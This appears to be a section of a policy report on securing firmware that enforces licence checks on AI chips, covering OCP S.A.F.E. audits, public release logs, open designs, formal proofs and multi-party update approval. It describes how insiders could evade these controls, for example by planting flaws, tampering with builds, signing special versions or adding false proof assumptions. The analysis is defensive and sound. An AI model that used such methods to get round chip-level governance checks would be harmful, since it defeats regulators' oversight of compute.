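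The device maker chooses a security firm that the programme has approved and gives it the source code, including the code in read-only memory. The firm's experts inspect the code mostly by hand. They look for hard-coded passwords, debugging access left in the production version, and ways around secure boot. They also list sensitive functions such as remote control. The maker fixes what it can, and the firm checks the fixes.

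The firm then writes two reports. The detailed one goes to the maker, usually under a confidentiality agreement. The short one, intended for publication, is a signed, machine-readable file that lists vulnerabilities with severity scores and identifies the firmware by its hash. A data centre can compare that hash with the one its chips report through attestation. Every production version needs its own assessment.

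*OCP S.A.F.E. How-to* (Kondziela, Dragusin and Anderson, 2025), a guide from the security firm NCC Group, explains that nobody passes or fails a S.A.F.E. review. The short report shows only that a review took place and followed a common method. Nothing is published unless the maker asks for it, though the reviewers can refuse to issue a report if the maker withheld too much information. The maker may also delay publication of a serious finding, typically for up to 90 days, to prepare a fix. For later releases, the reviewers concentrate on what has changed. This makes frequent audits affordable, but if the reviewers missed a planted flaw the first time, they may never examine that code closely again.

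The framework's rules are meant to keep reviewers independent. A new firm spends a year on probation, and later endorsements last one to three years. The framework excludes any firm that belongs to the company it audits or is affiliated with a seller of exploits. The maker still chooses which approved firm to hire.

Two changes would make S.A.F.E. more useful for governance firmware. First, the reviewers could rebuild the firmware from the source code they read. The framework's steps do not include a rebuild, so the reviewers rely on the maker's claim that this source matches the finished file whose hash appears in their report. Their rebuild could also count as one of the two in the signing rule. Second, the review starts from a threat model, a list of possible attackers and what they want, and for a licence check that list must include the data-centre operator. Operators themselves mainly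 want protection from outsiders and from each other's software.

AMD, Intel and SK hynix took part when the Open Compute Project launched S.A.F.E. in October 2023. That year, Microsoft reported that AMD had prototyped a short report for its MI300X AI chip, SK hynix had published one for a storage drive, and Intel planned a demonstration. Companies were still joining in 2026. EconoTimes' *PUFsecurity's PUFrt Gains OCP Approval With Two Low-Severity Findings* (2026) reports that the chip-security supplier PUFsecurity gained recognition in October after a review that covered physical attacks.

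Buyers may push more chipmakers to take part. In January 2026 the Open Compute Project published S.O.L.I.D., a set of security requirements for data-centre devices. It requires a S.A.F.E. review of the source code and publication of the short report, but a product with known vulnerabilities can still qualify. S.O.L.I.D. also makes rollback protection mandatory. Semiconductor Engineering's *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture*, which promotes one company's S.A.F.E. review service, predicts that the two programmes will become the default for corporate purchasing.

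### Public logs of released firmware

An audit covers only the file whose hash is in the report. A dishonest company could send most customers that file and sign a special version for a few others, and every chip would accept either one. A public log would make this harder. The company would have to list every release in a record that anyone can read and nobody can secretly rewrite, and data centres would reject firmware that was not listed. The special version would then be visible in the log, and people could question it.

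Such logs usually combine the hashes of their entries in pairs, repeatedly, until one value remains. Changing any entry changes that value. To prove that a file is among *n* entries, the log's operator supplies about log₂ *n* hashes. For a million releases that is 20 hashes, or 960 bytes with SHA-384, so even a small device could check the proof.

Engineers from Microsoft and KonaSense planned to present a log of this kind at the Open Compute Project's October 2026 summit, according to CHIPS Alliance (2026), an open-hardware group. Their proposal concerns the firmware of the controller that manages a server. Manufacturers now sign that firmware as one image, so nobody can update or check part of it separately. The proposal would give each package its own log entry and extend the S.A.F.E. reports to match. If a chipmaker did the same and put its licence check in a separate package, outsiders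 could see which releases had changed it, even without the source code.

An official release with a planted flaw would appear in the log like any other, as the xz releases would have. Once someone discovered the flaw, the log would help investigators identify the affected versions.

### Open designs and small governance code

Publishing the source code would let outsiders inspect it as well as compare hashes. Caliptra is a reusable, open-source security block that handles jobs such as secure boot and attestation in processors, graphics chips and storage drives. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia defined it together, according to the Open Compute Project's *Cloud security integrating trust into every chip*. OpenTitan is another open-source project for security chips. A company that used either design could let competitors and foreign governments inspect its most sensitive code without revealing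 the rest of the chip.

An outside audit of Caliptra, which NCC Group conducted under S.A.F.E., found 26 vulnerabilities, and the project fixed them before the report came out. But publishing code does not guarantee that anyone will notice a flaw. Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) describes how an unreleased AI model helped find a flaw in EDK II, the open-source project behind most server firmware. The code had been open to inspection for all 18 years. AI reviewers may shorten such delays, and they need no permission to read open code.

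A designer can also hide a weakness in an open design by making a harmful choice look arbitrary. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, cite speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. They suggest that rival countries review a design together and require a justification for every choice. If some countries still distrusted the design, they could develop a new one jointly.

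Less code is easier to review and audit. Suppose a careful reviewer can check 200 lines an hour. A licence check of 10,000 lines would take 50 hours, so several people could read all of it before each release. A million lines of general firmware would take 5,000 hours, more than two years of full-time work. But the chip must keep the licence check separate from the rest of the firmware. If the memory-management code can overwrite the licence counter, an insider can put the flaw in that code, and a review of the licence check will not find it.

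### What a formal proof covers

If the governance code is small enough, the company can prove things about it. Formal verification uses mathematics to show that a program meets a written specification for every possible input, not only the tested ones. A specification for a licence check might state that the chip accepts licence *L* at time *t* only if

- the regulator's signature on *L* is valid;
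- *L* names this chip;
- the expiry date in *L* is a real date;
- *t* is no later than that date.

The engineer's licence check in the earlier example accepted one invalid expiry date. This breaks the third condition, so no valid proof of the check could exist. The signing system could refuse to sign without a proof for the exact revision.

seL4, the small core of an operating system, shows that this is possible for real software. According to Enyedi (2026), in *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age*, researchers proved that its roughly 10,000 lines of C met their specification, and later extended the proof to the machine code. The extension matters for the build, because a compiler that secretly added behaviour would produce machine code that no longer matched. Developers have kept the proof up to date through years of changes to the program.

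A proof covers only what its specification states. The specification above does not require the usage counter to fall, so a chip could satisfy it and still run for ever on one licence. Proofs also depend on assumptions about the hardware, which fail if a voltage disturbance makes the processor skip an instruction. An insider could add an assumption that is never true. Anything can be proved from such an assumption, so the checking program would accept the proof even though it established nothing about the real chip. Reviewers therefore have to read the specification and its assumptions as carefully as code. A regulator could write the specification without access to the company's source.

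Enyedi considers full verification too expensive for most software. That may change, because AI systems can now write long proofs. A small program checks every step of a proof, so its author does not have to be trustworthy and could even be the AI model that wrote the code. People would still need to decide whether the specification covered everything the rule required.

### Updates that several parties must approve

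So far, the company alone decides what to sign. The flexHEG proposal would take away that power. Petrie and Aarne propose that the chip accept an update to its rules only if enough stakeholders, chosen in advance, have authorised it. The stakeholders might be the chipmaker, several governments and an international body. Different kinds of update could need different approvals, and an update could change the rules for accepting later ones.

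Co-signers who receive only a hash cannot inspect the code, so they add as little protection as the second employee at a signing session. If each co-signer can read the code and rebuild the file from it, the firmware gains reviewers with different training and employers, some of whom want to find flaws that others would welcome. This is more promising than adding colleagues from the same firmware team, though a subtle flaw could still get past all of them.

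Requiring more approvals makes a bad update harder to force through but a good one easier to block. If an update needs *k* approvals from *n* parties, forcing a bad one through takes *k* parties acting together, and blocking a good one takes *n* − *k* + 1.

| Approvals required from five parties | Parties that can force an update through | Parties that can block one |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 |
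| 5 | 5 | 1 |

Suppose there are five parties, and each independently has a 2% chance of withholding approval from a legitimate update because of a dispute or a lost key. If all five must approve, the chance that at least one blocks the update is 9.6%. If three approvals are enough, the chance that the update is blocked falls below 0.01%, but any three parties can then impose firmware on the other two. An update that changes the approval rules should need more support than an ordinary fix, because otherwise one bad update could remove the protection against later ones.

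Aarne and Petrie also consider firmware updates that expire. Expiry would keep every chip on recent rules and, like compulsory updates, limit how long an owner could keep a flawed release. But if the old firmware expired before the parties agreed on a replacement, chips everywhere could stop working, and one government could threaten such a shutdown to win an unrelated dispute.

Aarne and Petrie list possible remedies, including extending a version's lifetime when the parties disagree and falling back on a baseline set of rules. An extension keeps the chips running but can prolong a flaw. For example, a country whose companies benefited from a broken licence counter could reject the correction and keep using the flawed version. With a fallback, a country that blocked the correction would lose whatever the newer rules allowed. The baseline rules would need especially careful review, because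 every chip would depend on them during a dispute.

More approvals also delay urgent fixes. If five parties each take two weeks to inspect an update, the process takes two weeks when they work at the same time and ten when each waits for the one before. Installation adds to the delay. According to Anthropic, the EDK II fix could take months to reach machines in use. The parties could agree on a faster procedure for emergencies, but an insider would then have a reason to describe a malicious change as an emergency fix. It might be safer to let a small group quickly block a dangerous version but require the full procedure for its replacement, provided that chips had a sound version to run in the meantime.

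### Threats and controls compared

In the table below, a control "stops" an attack if the company cannot sign the malicious file or the chip will not run it. It "may detect" an attack if somebody might notice it, possibly only after release. The administrator in the table suspends the review requirement to merge a change.

| Control | Dishonest author | Author with colluding reviewer | Build engineer | Administrator | Dishonest company |
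|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two signers who see only a hash | Misses | Misses | Misses | Misses | Misses |
| Two-party review of the final revision | May detect | Misses | Misses | Misses | Misses |
| Unbroken review record and two-person control of settings | Misses | Misses | Misses | Stops | Misses |
| Isolated build with provenance | Misses | Misses | Stops, unless the engineer runs the platform | Misses | Misses |
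| Two matching independent rebuilds | Misses | Misses | Stops | Misses | Misses |
| Outside source audit | May detect | May detect | Misses, unless the auditor rebuilds | May detect | May detect |
| Public log | Misses | Misses | Misses | Misses | May detect special versions |
| Open source that outsiders can rebuild | May detect | May detect | May detect | May detect | May detect |
| Formal proof that outsiders can rerun | Stops breaches of the specification | Stops breaches of the specification | Misses, unless it covers the machine code | Stops breaches of the specification | Stops breaches, if outsiders can also rebuild the file |
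| Approval by stakeholders who read and rebuild | May detect | May detect | Stops | May detect | May detect |

Internal controls can stop a build engineer or administrator who acts alone. They are much weaker against a programmer who disguises a flaw well, and the company can order its staff to ignore them.

Controls that require more accomplices may still help against a dishonest company, because any accomplice might talk. Baker and colleagues propose whistleblower programmes as a separate way to check compliance, and note that the programmes' effectiveness depends on how many accomplices are involved and how loyal they remain. If each accomplice has an independent 5% chance of reporting the scheme, the chance that at least one reports it is 10% with two accomplices and 26% with six.

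### Trade secrets, cost and diminishing returns

Chipmakers object that outside reviewers could leak designs worth billions of dollars. S.A.F.E. exists partly to address this objection. One firm reviews the code under a confidentiality agreement, and many customers rely on its published report, so the maker doesn't have to show each of them its source. This works for customers who trust the firm. If a rival government insists on reviewing the code itself, the best response is to publish the small governance program and keep the rest closed.

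Cost is a fair objection, especially for a small firmware team. Automation helps with routine checks, as it does at Google, and a shared audit saves each customer from paying for its own. Hardware that rivals can trust costs more. Aarne and Petrie describe duplicate security processors, one from each of two rival blocs, whose outputs would have to match before the chip could continue. They suggest this might raise the overhead from, for example, 5% to 10% of the chip's cost, which they think a government could accept.

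Each additional outside auditor helps less than the one before, as with code reviewers, because a new one can catch only what the others missed. A first independent rebuild can catch build tampering, which an auditor who reads only the source cannot see. A chipmaker with one auditor and no independent rebuild should therefore pay for the rebuild before hiring a second auditor.
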